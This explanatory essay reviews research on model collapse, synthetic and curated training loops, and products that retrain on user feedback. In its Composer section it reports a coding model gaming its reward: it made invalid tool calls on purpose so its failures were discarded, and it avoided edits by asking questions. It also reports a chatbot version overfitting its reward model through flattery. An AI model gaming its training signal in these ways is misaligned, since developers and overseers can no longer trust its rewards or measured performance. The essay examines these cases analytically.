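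The 3% figure probably doesn't carry over to other kinds of data, because the same loop can affect datasets very differently. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, retrained image models from scratch each round using only the previous model's images. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable but became repetitive. With a more varied set of photographs, most of the objects disappeared within five rounds, leaving textures and blobs of colour. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to how compressible the data is. A few features are enough to describe a digit, so a model can lose a lot of variety and still draw a recognisable one.

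*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an even smaller share of synthetic data, as little as 1%, can stop larger training sets from improving the model in a regression problem. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. Gerstgrasser's team asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds, so an error that levels off counts as a success. Dohmatob's team asked whether more data keeps helping, as it would if all the data were real, so they would call the same plateau collapse.

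The type of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of large-scale pretraining. Mixing AI paraphrases of existing text with natural text did no harm at the scales it covered, but AI-written textbook-style passages often did harm, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. A paraphrase keeps much of its source's content, including rare facts, while a model writing a textbook passage has to supply the content itself.

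The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analysed networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can train only on synthetic data and avoid collapse if the source of that data is stable. For instance, Microsoft's engineers trained Copilot on edits predicted by a stronger model outside the loop, so errors could not build up over rounds.

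There is probably no single safe share of synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) suggests 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial tasks, but cites no experiments for these figures.

### Disagreement over the word "collapse"

Part of the dispute is about terminology. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. The strictest counts any increase in error compared with training on real data. Another requires error to grow without limit. Others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases, or the appearance of invented data.

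In one experiment, a measure of error for an image model doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped rising. (Schaeffer was also a lead author of that paper, so he isn't neutral on this question.) Someone choosing training data would want to know both that error doubled and that it then levelled off, and either label conveys only one of these facts.

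Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, the expected distance between the original curve and the refitted one grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the curve's centre drifting further from its starting point, though it is easily mistaken for an effect of the shrinking variance. With 100 samples per round and unbiased estimates, the average squared distance of the centre from its starting point equals the original variance after 100 rounds.

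Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long total collapse would take. In the model behind the leap-year example, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of training examples times the entropy of the data, a measure of its variety. There are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, so they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This is a good argument against expecting a model that can produce only one sentence, but the leap-year script could disappear much sooner, with a 37% chance of being lost in the first round.

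They think a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely, because developers keep old data, filter it better and train on more of it (Meta went from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3). They do expect models to lose some rare content, but don't know how much or how quickly. The evidence supports both predictions, although nobody has run many rounds of the experiment on a frontier model.

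### How much of the web is AI-written?

AI-written text is already common online. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through an AI detector. About 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. In samples from early 2026, the share was about 9% for .com addresses and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

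The 10% figure is probably slightly too high, because the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. The 35% figure is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web. But a separate study of newly published websites also found 35% using a different method.

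We can't predict collapse from either figure, because developers don't train on a random sample of web pages. Suppose 10% of a collection is AI-written, and a filter keeps 30% of the AI text and 90% of the human text. The AI share falls to 3.6%. But a filter that selects for smooth prose might keep 90% of the AI text and only 30% of the human text, and the share would then rise to 25%.

AI text on the web also accumulates alongside human writing more than it replaces it. Older human writing is still there, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already have copies of it. But those copies contain nothing about later events, so AI text could still do harm by making new human writing harder to find. People also choose which AI text to publish and often edit it first, so much of the text that Pew's detector flagged may not be uncorrected output.

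## Where does the loop settle when people select or check the data?

Selection can make a loop improve when it would otherwise hold steady at best, because each decision to keep or reject an output adds outside information. In theory, however, the improvement lasts only until the model has learned all it can from the person or program making the selections, and by then it has also learned that selector's mistakes.

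### Generate, verify, retrain

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a cycle in which a model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones. Their mathematics covers linear regression, but estimating a single average shows how the cycle works.

Suppose the online shop wants to know the average cost of posting a parcel. The true average is $10, with a standard deviation of $1. The first model, fitted to a few real parcels, estimates the average at $11.50, so it generates imaginary costs scattered around that figure. A clerk who believes the average is $10.50 rejects any cost more than $2 away from $10.50. About 16% of the generated costs are above $12.50 and almost none are below $8.50, so the accepted costs average $11.22, which becomes the next model's estimate.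 The clerk's rejections have moved the estimate closer to the true average, although the clerk never stated a figure.

The clerk's bias is 50 cents, the gap between belief and truth. With unlimited examples in every round, the estimates develop like this:

| Round | Estimate from a poor start | Error | Estimate from a good start | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.50 | $1.50 | $9.80 | $0.20 |
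| 1 | $11.22 | $1.22 | $9.98 | $0.02 |
| 2 | $11.03 | $1.03 | $10.11 | $0.11 |
| 4 | $10.81 | $0.81 | $10.27 | $0.27 |
| Long run | $10.50 | $0.50 | $10.50 | $0.50 |

From the poor start, the error falls by two thirds and then stays at that level. From the good start, the first round removes almost all of the error, so a team that tested only that round would conclude that the loop works. In later rounds, the estimate passes the true value and keeps moving away from it.

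Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to what they call the verifier's knowledge centre, here $10.50, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. After k rounds, the expected squared distance from the centre is at most

ρ^(2k) × initial squared distance + noise

where ρ is a number below 1. In this example ρ is about 0.77, so each round removes roughly 23% of the remaining distance once the estimate is close. A more selective clerk, who accepted only costs within $1 of $10.50, would remove about 71% per round. Selectivity changes the speed but not the destination. If the clerk accepts only 100 examples in every round, the noise never fades, and the estimate keeps varying around $10.50 by about 14 cents. Without a verifier ρ would be 1, so nothing would pull the estimate anywhere and only the noise would remain.

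### When does filtering help?

Filtering lowers variance and adds bias. Variance here means how much the estimate would change if the shop had recorded different parcels. The clerk reduces it by pulling every possible starting estimate towards the same point. But that point is 50 cents too high, so the clerk also introduces an error that more data won't remove.

Which effect is larger depends on how good the model already is. If the first model learned from four real parcels, its average squared error is 0.25, and one round of the clerk's filtering reduces this to about 0.15. If it learned from 400, the error is only 0.0025, and the same filtering raises it more than sixfold, to about 0.016. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, where a verifier with a small bias improved the model and one with a large bias made it worse.

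An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth, but this takes more than one round, even with unlimited examples. The team considers a mildly biased verifier the most realistic case. A program that checks mathematical proofs is nearly unbiased about whether a proof is valid, so the limit imposed by bias should matter much less there. It would still matter for judgements such as which theorems are worth proving.

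### Tests on digits and news summaries

To test the theory on images, Yi and colleagues trained a small model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds. In each round, a second model scored the generated digits for realism, and the best 10% went into the next training set. The team measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. The filtered loop reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Quality deteriorated badly when the team retrained without the filter.

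That is a big improvement from 500 images, but the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000, so the loop mostly passed on knowledge the team already had in another form. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, the gains levelled off early or reversed. The loop also passed on knowledge slowly, since picking the best tenth conveys at most about half a bit per image.

The team applied the 10% cut to each digit separately because the easiest digits to draw would otherwise have dominated the training set. The verifier still tended to reject unusual versions of a digit, which probably contributed to the plateau.

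The second test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. The verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries whose words overlapped most with summaries written by people. Over 15 rounds, the score on new articles rose and then levelled off, while the score for an unfiltered loop fluctuated around its starting point. This verifier relied on the human-written summaries, so a developer who had them could simply have trained on them. The team used the same word-overlap score for filtering and testing, so the experiment couldn't have detected drift towards summaries that share words with the human ones but are worse in other ways.

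### Selecting what people like

People often choose between outputs without checking whether any of them is correct. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones users asked to see in higher resolution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when a model trains on such choices round after round.

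Suppose half of a model's pictures look like photographs and half like paintings. A website shows two random pictures at a time, and users who see one of each pick the photograph 60% of the time. If p is the share of photographs, both pictures are photographs with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of photographs among the chosen pictures, and so in the next model's output, is

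p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The share of photographs rises from 50% to 55% in the first round, then to about 60% and 65% in the next two. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and almost 99% after twenty. By then the model has nearly stopped making paintings, although users would still pick the painting in 40% of mixed pairs. Showing users more pictures speeds this up. If they choose among four on the same basis, the share of photographs reaches 57.5% after the first round instead of 55%.

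Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward rises in every round, by at least an amount proportional to how much the reward varies between outputs. If a photograph is worth 1.5 points and a painting 1, which matches the 60:40 choices, the average rises by 0.025 points in the first round and by about 0.012 in the tenth. The gains shrink because each round leaves less variety in the outputs. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs that users like best.

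Repeated selection by users is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. When users choose from a very large number of options, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t. Each extra round therefore weakens the penalty without anyone deciding to weaken it.

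The team tested this with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the proportions of the classes became steadily more unequal. A developer who filters for "clear" pictures or "well-written" text could lose whole categories in the same way.

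### Reference data protects variety and limits the gain

Mixing reference data into every round prevents the takeover. If half of each round's training data is a fixed set with equal numbers of photographs and paintings, the share of photographs follows

next p = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.2p − 0.2p²)

and settles at 55%. Other mixtures give these results:

| Reference data in each round | Long-run share of photographs |
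|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 50.6% |

As with the coin flips, a little reference data keeps paintings from disappearing, but keeping them common takes a lot. The same data also limits what the loop can achieve. With 50% reference data, endless rounds of selection move the model about as far as one round would with none. Reference data preserves both variety worth keeping and mistakes that users are right to reject.

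When two thirds of the training data in Ferbach and colleagues' image test was real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose for a while before levelling off.

### What if the people selecting disagree?

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) added random differences between raters to the model. They found that even with these differences, a loop without reference data converges to the outputs with the highest average utility, and the rest disappear.

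The result depends on how these analyses represent disagreement among users. They give each picture its own independent random adjustment, whereas a real person brings the same tastes to every picture. Consistent tastes can protect variety. Suppose half of the users prefer photographs to paintings at odds of 1.5 to 1, the other half prefer paintings at the same odds, and everyone chooses from a very large selection. If photographs have fallen to 10% of the output, their fans still pick them 14.3% of the time and the painting fans 6.9%, for an average of 10.6%, so photographs slowly recover. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes something similar: deliberately alternating between two conflicting reward functions that represent different groups of users. Averaging everyone's ratings into one score removes this protection.

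Zhao and colleagues also showed that without reference data, a tiny change in reward can completely change the endpoint. If users pick the photograph over the painting 50.1% of the time, photographs eventually take over, but if they pick it 49.9% of the time, paintings do. The change is slow when the advantage is this small. Photographs would need about 1,100 rounds to go from 50% to 90%, compared with about ten if users picked them 60% of the time.

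With enough reference data, the loop settles at the same endpoint wherever it starts. If users choose among K options, a reference share above (K − 1)/K guarantees this, which means above 50% for two options and above 75% for four. With two options and 75% reference data, errors of up to 0.1 in the reward shift at most 2.5% of the model's output, however many rounds the developer runs. A smaller share may be enough. In the example with photographs and paintings, even 1% gave a single endpoint, but nobody has worked out in general what happens below the threshold.

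### When users' tastes move with the model

So far the judge has stood still. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes move towards whatever the model shows them. The first of their two equations updates the model:

p_next(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x)

p(x) is the share of output x in the model's output, and p_ref(x) is its share in the reference data. η is the fraction of training data that users selected from the model's output. H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies the share of x, which in the first round of the photograph example was 1.1 for photographs and 0.9 for paintings. In words, the next model is a blend of the reference data and the current model's output, with that output reweighted by what users chose.

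The second equation updates the users:

w_next = Proj[(1 − β) × w + β × φ̄(p_next)]

The list of numbers w describes how much users like each feature, such as bright colours, and φ̄(p_next) is the average of those features in the new model's output. β is how fast tastes adapt, and Proj scales w down if its overall size gets too large. New tastes are mostly the old tastes, plus a small step towards what the model now produces. Tastes also influence the model, because H depends on w, and this links the two equations.

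Without reference data, any type of output with distinctive features can take over if it starts with a large enough lead. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. If users' tastes are fixed, the winner is at least what they liked best to begin with, but if their tastes move, it may be something that happened to be common early on. A developer can't tell the difference from users' satisfaction, because in these equations their tastes end up matching the winner exactly, which maximizes the reward whichever output won. The developer would have to compare the outputs with what users wanted before the loop began.

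The experiments support the lock-in but barely test the role of changing tastes. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in a CIFAR-10 model's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats shifted the output toward cats. But tastes moved by only 1% per round, or at most 18% over the run, so selection with fixed tastes would have produced nearly the same result. The experiments don't show whether real users adapt this way, although the team cites other experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions.

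When 90% of the training data was reference data, all ten classes stayed near their original shares from either starting preference. The proof doesn't cover this case, because at the preference strength used in the experiment, it guarantees a single endpoint only if selected AI output makes up less than about one in ten billion training examples. The team acknowledges that its constants are worst-case, and in practice the loop seems much easier to stabilise.

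Choosing the reference data carefully can save money. In one test, each of four endangered classes had to stay at or above 8% of the output, and pictures of those classes were expensive to collect. A balanced reference set making up half the training data cost 41,000 units per round and missed the target for all four classes. A balanced set making up 80% met it for 65,600. A set weighted towards the endangered classes met it for about 44,000 while making up only a third of the training data. This suggests that developers should spend their budget for human-made data on whatever users' choices are driving out.

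### Several models at once

Models also train on one another's output, which can reverse the effect of selection. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), one image model served simulated users who liked warm colours, and another served users who liked cool ones. Each trained on half real and half selected pictures, some of which came from the other model. The researchers gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected pictures per round, raising the share of selected pictures from 50% to 60%. The warm model got better at pleasing its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the cool model, but got worse when that share was larger.

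More human feedback therefore isn't always better, even if every choice is sincere. The outcome depends on whose choices they are and which outputs people had to choose from. The two models still stabilized, and Zhang and colleagues proved that they must if both use enough real data. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed that models that share output in larger networks also become more alike, though they showed this only for loops without human selection.

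### Good data and a bad training objective

Even a loop with a reliable verifier can fail if the developer trains on the accepted data in the wrong way. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter coding model delete unneeded files from a computer. A program counted an attempt as successful if it removed at least 5% of the unneeded files, left the protected files alone and kept the system usable. In each round, they trained a new add-on to the same original model on 500 fixed examples and the successful attempts from up to three recent rounds, so only data passed from one round to the next.

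With ordinary fine-tuning, every run ended within eight rounds because the model no longer succeeded often enough to fill the next training set. The best method, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning, completed all ten rounds in all three runs and ended with a success rate of 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes hardest on words in the example to which the model gives a low probability. The anchored method greatly weakens that push, from 0.90 to 0.09 for a word with a 10% chance, and also penalises the model for moving away from the original one. Ng and Dodgson suggest that together these changes stop unusual details in a few successful attempts from redirecting the whole model.

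The problem was the training method, not the data. A method that used the weaker push without the penalty had a success rate of 22.2% in round six. When the researchers retrained on the same data with the anchored method, the rate was 66.8%. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that the corrections or selections behind it are worthless, and it may be worth keeping the data and changing the training.

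In one run that switched to the anchored method midway, successes rose from 80 to 187 out of 200 in a single round, but the number of different scripts the model wrote fell from 190 to 22. The pass mark affected what the model learned. In round six, the anchored method succeeded most often but removed only 18.2% of the disposable files on average, while a method that succeeded less often removed 26.3%.

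The methods may rank differently in other settings. The study used one model and one task, and ordinary fine-tuning had worked in an earlier project that collected 4,500 examples per round instead of 1,000.

### From selection to correction

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and they used a formula, a classifier or a program in place of people. Most of the proofs also assume that each model reproduces its training data perfectly. The long-run results should therefore be more reliable about the direction of change than about its speed. The time it takes to reach the long run also varies a lot between products. Twenty rounds take less than two days at Cursor's pace, but several years for a developer that releases a model every few months.

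The biggest gap in the theory is that it covers selection but not rewriting. In the equations of Ferbach and colleagues, as in the leap-year example, an output whose share is zero stays at zero, however much people would like it. This is too strict, because a real model can sometimes generalise to outputs that weren't in its training data. A correction can put the missing output into the training data directly, and even rare corrections can have a large effect if selection then spreads them. Suppose users rewrite 1% of a model's answers into a better kind that it has never produced, and that from then on people prefer the new kind in 60% of comparisons. Selection alone would then raise its share from 1% to more than half of all answers in 25 rounds.

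Even with rewriting, the loop is limited by what the judge knows. If the clerk at the online shop replaced bad costs instead of rejecting them, the new figures would be scattered around the clerk's mistaken estimate of $10.50, and the model would reach that estimate sooner.

### What if the verifier keeps learning?

The loop can get past this limit only if the verifier improves, and it matters where the verifier's new knowledge comes from. Suppose the model closes a quarter of the gap to the clerk's estimate in every round, while the clerk, who is also influenced by the model, closes 5% of it. If the model starts at $11.50 and the clerk at $10.50, both estimates settle at about $10.67. The clerk's estimate is now further from the truth than before, and because the two estimates agree, comparing them gives no sign of a mistake.

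Now suppose the clerk also looks at some real invoices each round, which removes 10% of the clerk's own error. Both estimates then converge to the true $10, and their errors eventually shrink by about 8% per round. If the clerk ignored the model and relied only on the invoices, the errors would shrink by 10% per round. Closing the gap between the model and the clerk faster wouldn't help the model for long, because it can't keep improving faster than the clerk learns. So for human corrections to compound, people would have to keep learning from something other than the model, and the model would have to help them learn faster.

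## Do models trained on their users' corrections keep improving?

Several companies have improved their products by training on what users do with the output. Reported gains range from less than 1% to about 50%, partly because the companies measured different things. But most developers publish a single before-and-after comparison, which can't show whether later rounds of training help as much as the first. The longest public record covers eight releases of a chatbot, and its gains were uneven.

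### Echo: training on the code programmers leave behind

Echo gets its data from CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. Each user triggers about 273 completion requests a day, and every request contains the blocks of code before and after the cursor. Dong and colleagues use the code that ends up between the two blocks as the right answer to the request. The software records that code when the programmer starts editing another file or changes either block.

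A second model trims this answer to a piece that a user could check in seconds. A verifier model then discards samples where the context and the answer conflict, such as new code where the programmer seemed to be deleting things, along with samples that contain syntax errors, passwords or malicious patterns.

The team also adjusts the mixture. To teach the model when to suggest nothing, it includes one empty sample for every ten that contain code. With too many empty samples, the model made too few suggestions. The team keeps fewer of the edits to which the model assigns very low probability, since these are often large blocks pasted from elsewhere. But some of the discarded edits may contain facts the model lacked.

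Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model evidently learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers. The rate for outside users rose in every programming language, from about 10 percentage points for Java to 17 for Python.

The acceptance rate probably overstates the benefit, though. It rose by 39% in relative terms inside the company, while the AI's share of all code written rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. A model that makes fewer or shorter suggestions can produce this pattern, and Echo's data trains the model to do both.

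The five-month rise also isn't evidence of a self-reinforcing loop, in which a better model leads to more valuable corrections, which make the next model better still. Dong and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 50,000 samples, equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests, and spent the five months improving how they extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed the data. They can fix each flaw in that pipeline only once, so gains from this work could run out even if the corrections stay useful.

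It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from corrections. The training uses the surrounding code and the final code, but not the model's original suggestion, so a line a programmer typed without help counts the same as one the programmer corrected. The baseline model was trained on entirely different data. A better test would compare Echo with a model trained on 50,000 snippets that similar programmers wrote with the assistant switched off.

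Dong and colleagues expect further gains from more data because they saw no plateau. They tested the effect of more data only on Python, with 30,000 to 200,000 samples, and scored the models offline with BLEU, a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. Scores generally rose with the amount of data, apart from some outliers that they attribute to unstable training. But the range covers fewer than three doublings, and returns can diminish without reaching a plateau. In the second toy model above, for example, a system with r = 0.5 never stops improving, but it needs four times as many contributions to double its capability.

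### Cursor Tab: learning when to say nothing

Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, learns from whether users accept a suggestion, not from what they write instead. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 and a rejected one scores −0.25, so a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t, respectively.

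Cursor could have used a separate filter to hide weak suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, which found that Copilot used a small model to score each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid anything that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself, because Tab already has much more information about the code than 11 features can provide.

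The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged. The reward can still rise because users reject fewer suggestions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, its total reward would be 25 × 0.75 − 75 × 0.25 = 0. The new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 25 and reject about 54, for a reward of about 5.5.

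Interrupting users less is a real improvement, but the model can make it only once. After it has stopped showing every suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, it can raise the reward further only by writing better suggestions. The reward encourages this, but the published figures give little sign that it happened. Jackson and colleagues released new versions throughout the day during training, yet they report only how the final model compares with its predecessor.

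Acceptance also counts suggestions that users later rewrite or delete, so training makes the next model slightly more likely to repeat them.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Cursor uses a better measure for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. It checks whether the edit is still in the codebase later. Each training cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards and updates the whole model. Cursor then runs tests to catch any serious decline before release. It can complete this cycle in about five hours.

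In an A/B test, users kept the improved Composer model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds these gains took. If every five-hour round increased the number of edits kept by 2.28%, that number would more than double in a week. If the whole gain took a week, each round contributed about 0.07%. Short rounds let Cursor notice and undo mistakes quickly, but they don't make the gain per round larger.

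Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One involved tool calls, which it has to make to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task. Training made ordinary failures less likely but had no effect on failures with an invalid call, so invalid calls probably became more common by comparison. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as negative examples.

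The other trick, asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed it back towards editing, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Similarly, Tab earns zero when it makes no suggestion. That is useful when nobody has asked for a suggestion, but not when a user has asked for a change to the code.

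Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because users who are trying to get something done will object. They also write, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but both tricks worked because it didn't. User complaints may help reveal such problems, but engineers still had to find the cause and fix the reward by hand.

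### How much can a model learn from edits?

Researchers can control the quality of edits by simulating the users. Misra and colleagues had a small model write summaries and emails for a larger model that played the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative". A thorough editor fixed every violation, while a partial editor fixed only some. After one round of training, the researchers measured how much a thorough editor still had to change, relative to the length of the answer:

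| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Lower scores are better, and a score can exceed 1 if the editor changes more words than the answer contained. Imitating a partial editor's summaries barely helped, because the edited text still broke some of the hidden rules. Using both signals cut the editing of summaries by 78% when the edits were thorough, but it didn't help at all with partially edited emails. The best method therefore depends on how carefully people edit, which a developer may not know.

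In the theory behind these methods, Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to change worse answers into better ones, and always have a chance of at least g of producing the ideal answer. Editing then closes at least a fraction g of the gap between the model's answers and the ideal ones. If g is 0.3 and each new model reproduces the edited answers perfectly, no more than 0.7^5, or about 17%, of the original gap remains after five rounds of editing and retraining. Under these assumptions, the model is guaranteed to improve until it levels off at what users want, with most of the guaranteed gain in the early rounds.

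Airbnb has trained a model on edits from real support staff. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes notes while staff deal with a customer. When someone corrects a note, the corrected version goes straight into the model's prompt and affects later notes on that case. Airbnb also saves the edit for training. Some edits only reflect personal taste, so a language model and human reviewers check the edits, and a stronger model rewrites those that fail. Only before-and-after pairs that show a clear improvement enter the training set.

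One round of training on 8,000 edited examples raised the overall score, an average of completeness, truthfulness and conciseness, from 0.879 to 0.885 on 1,200 conversations. Nearly all of the gain was in completeness. An earlier stage of training on 30,000 ordinary examples had raised the score from 0.787 to 0.879, about four times as much per example. This difference is consistent with diminishing returns, although the edits were at a slight disadvantage because they came second and the notes were already almost always truthful.

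The gain is statistically significant, but GPT-4o graded the notes. In a separate check, it disagreed with an expert auditor about truthfulness in 6.5% of cases, so a slight bias in its grading could explain a difference this small. Wu and colleagues also report that staff spent 3% less time per case, but that figure compares taking notes throughout the conversation with summarising it at the end, so it doesn't measure what the edits added.

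### Learning from what users say next

Many people who dislike an answer write back instead of editing it. The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, described earlier, uses these replies to adjust the probabilities of individual words in the model's answer. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Training then lowers the probability of the extra words. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change.

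The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The training conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained about half as much on the helpfulness test and lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding.

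In tests with simulated users, the same method quickly adapted a model to individual tastes. After only 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. The researchers acknowledge that someone could exploit this fast learning by using repeated conversations to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

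Not every attempt has worked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint, and in the other it answered the original request from scratch. With conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the results were:

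| Training data | Vicuna-7B, short questions | Vicuna-7B, harder requests | Mistral-7B, short questions | Mistral-7B, harder requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved Vicuna's answers to short questions but made its answers to harder requests worse than before. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests were already clear. A model trained this way learns to answer the first message as if the user had already asked for more detail or another format, which is a mistake when the user wanted exactly what they first asked for.

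Rewarding every praised answer doesn't solve the problem either, because some users in the logs praised the model for going along with harmful requests.

Complaints may still be informative despite these results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback helps models fix problems they otherwise miss, and that AI judges often fail to recognise the fix. GPT-4 graded the tests in the table, so it may have missed some real improvements. More likely, the complaints contained useful information about their own conversations, but training applied it to others where it was wrong.

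### Does the gain per round hold steady?

Answering this question requires testing every new version, and the closest published example is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, which covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025, after the public launch, and tested each for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight raised engagement.

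The gains varied widely. Version 11 increased engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, by 4.5%, and depth, how much the active users did, by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8%, the largest breadth gain, and depth by 11.2%, so the gains weren't clearly shrinking by the seventh release. But some gains came from new features. Adding image generation in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10, which could send pictures without being asked, added another 2.1%.

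Version 12 failed because it had overfit to the reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for a typical successful release. On internal test conversations, it won only 43.7% of the time. It had also started using far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement rose again in the next three versions. The unusually high score was a sign of drift, and Meta could detect it because it also measured users' behavior.

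Most of the reward in this loop came from paid annotators, who ranked answers and rewrote bad ones. Meta found users' own reactions too easy to exploit. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model was being flattering. ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal had the same problem. Meta used predictions of these reactions only to help choose training examples.

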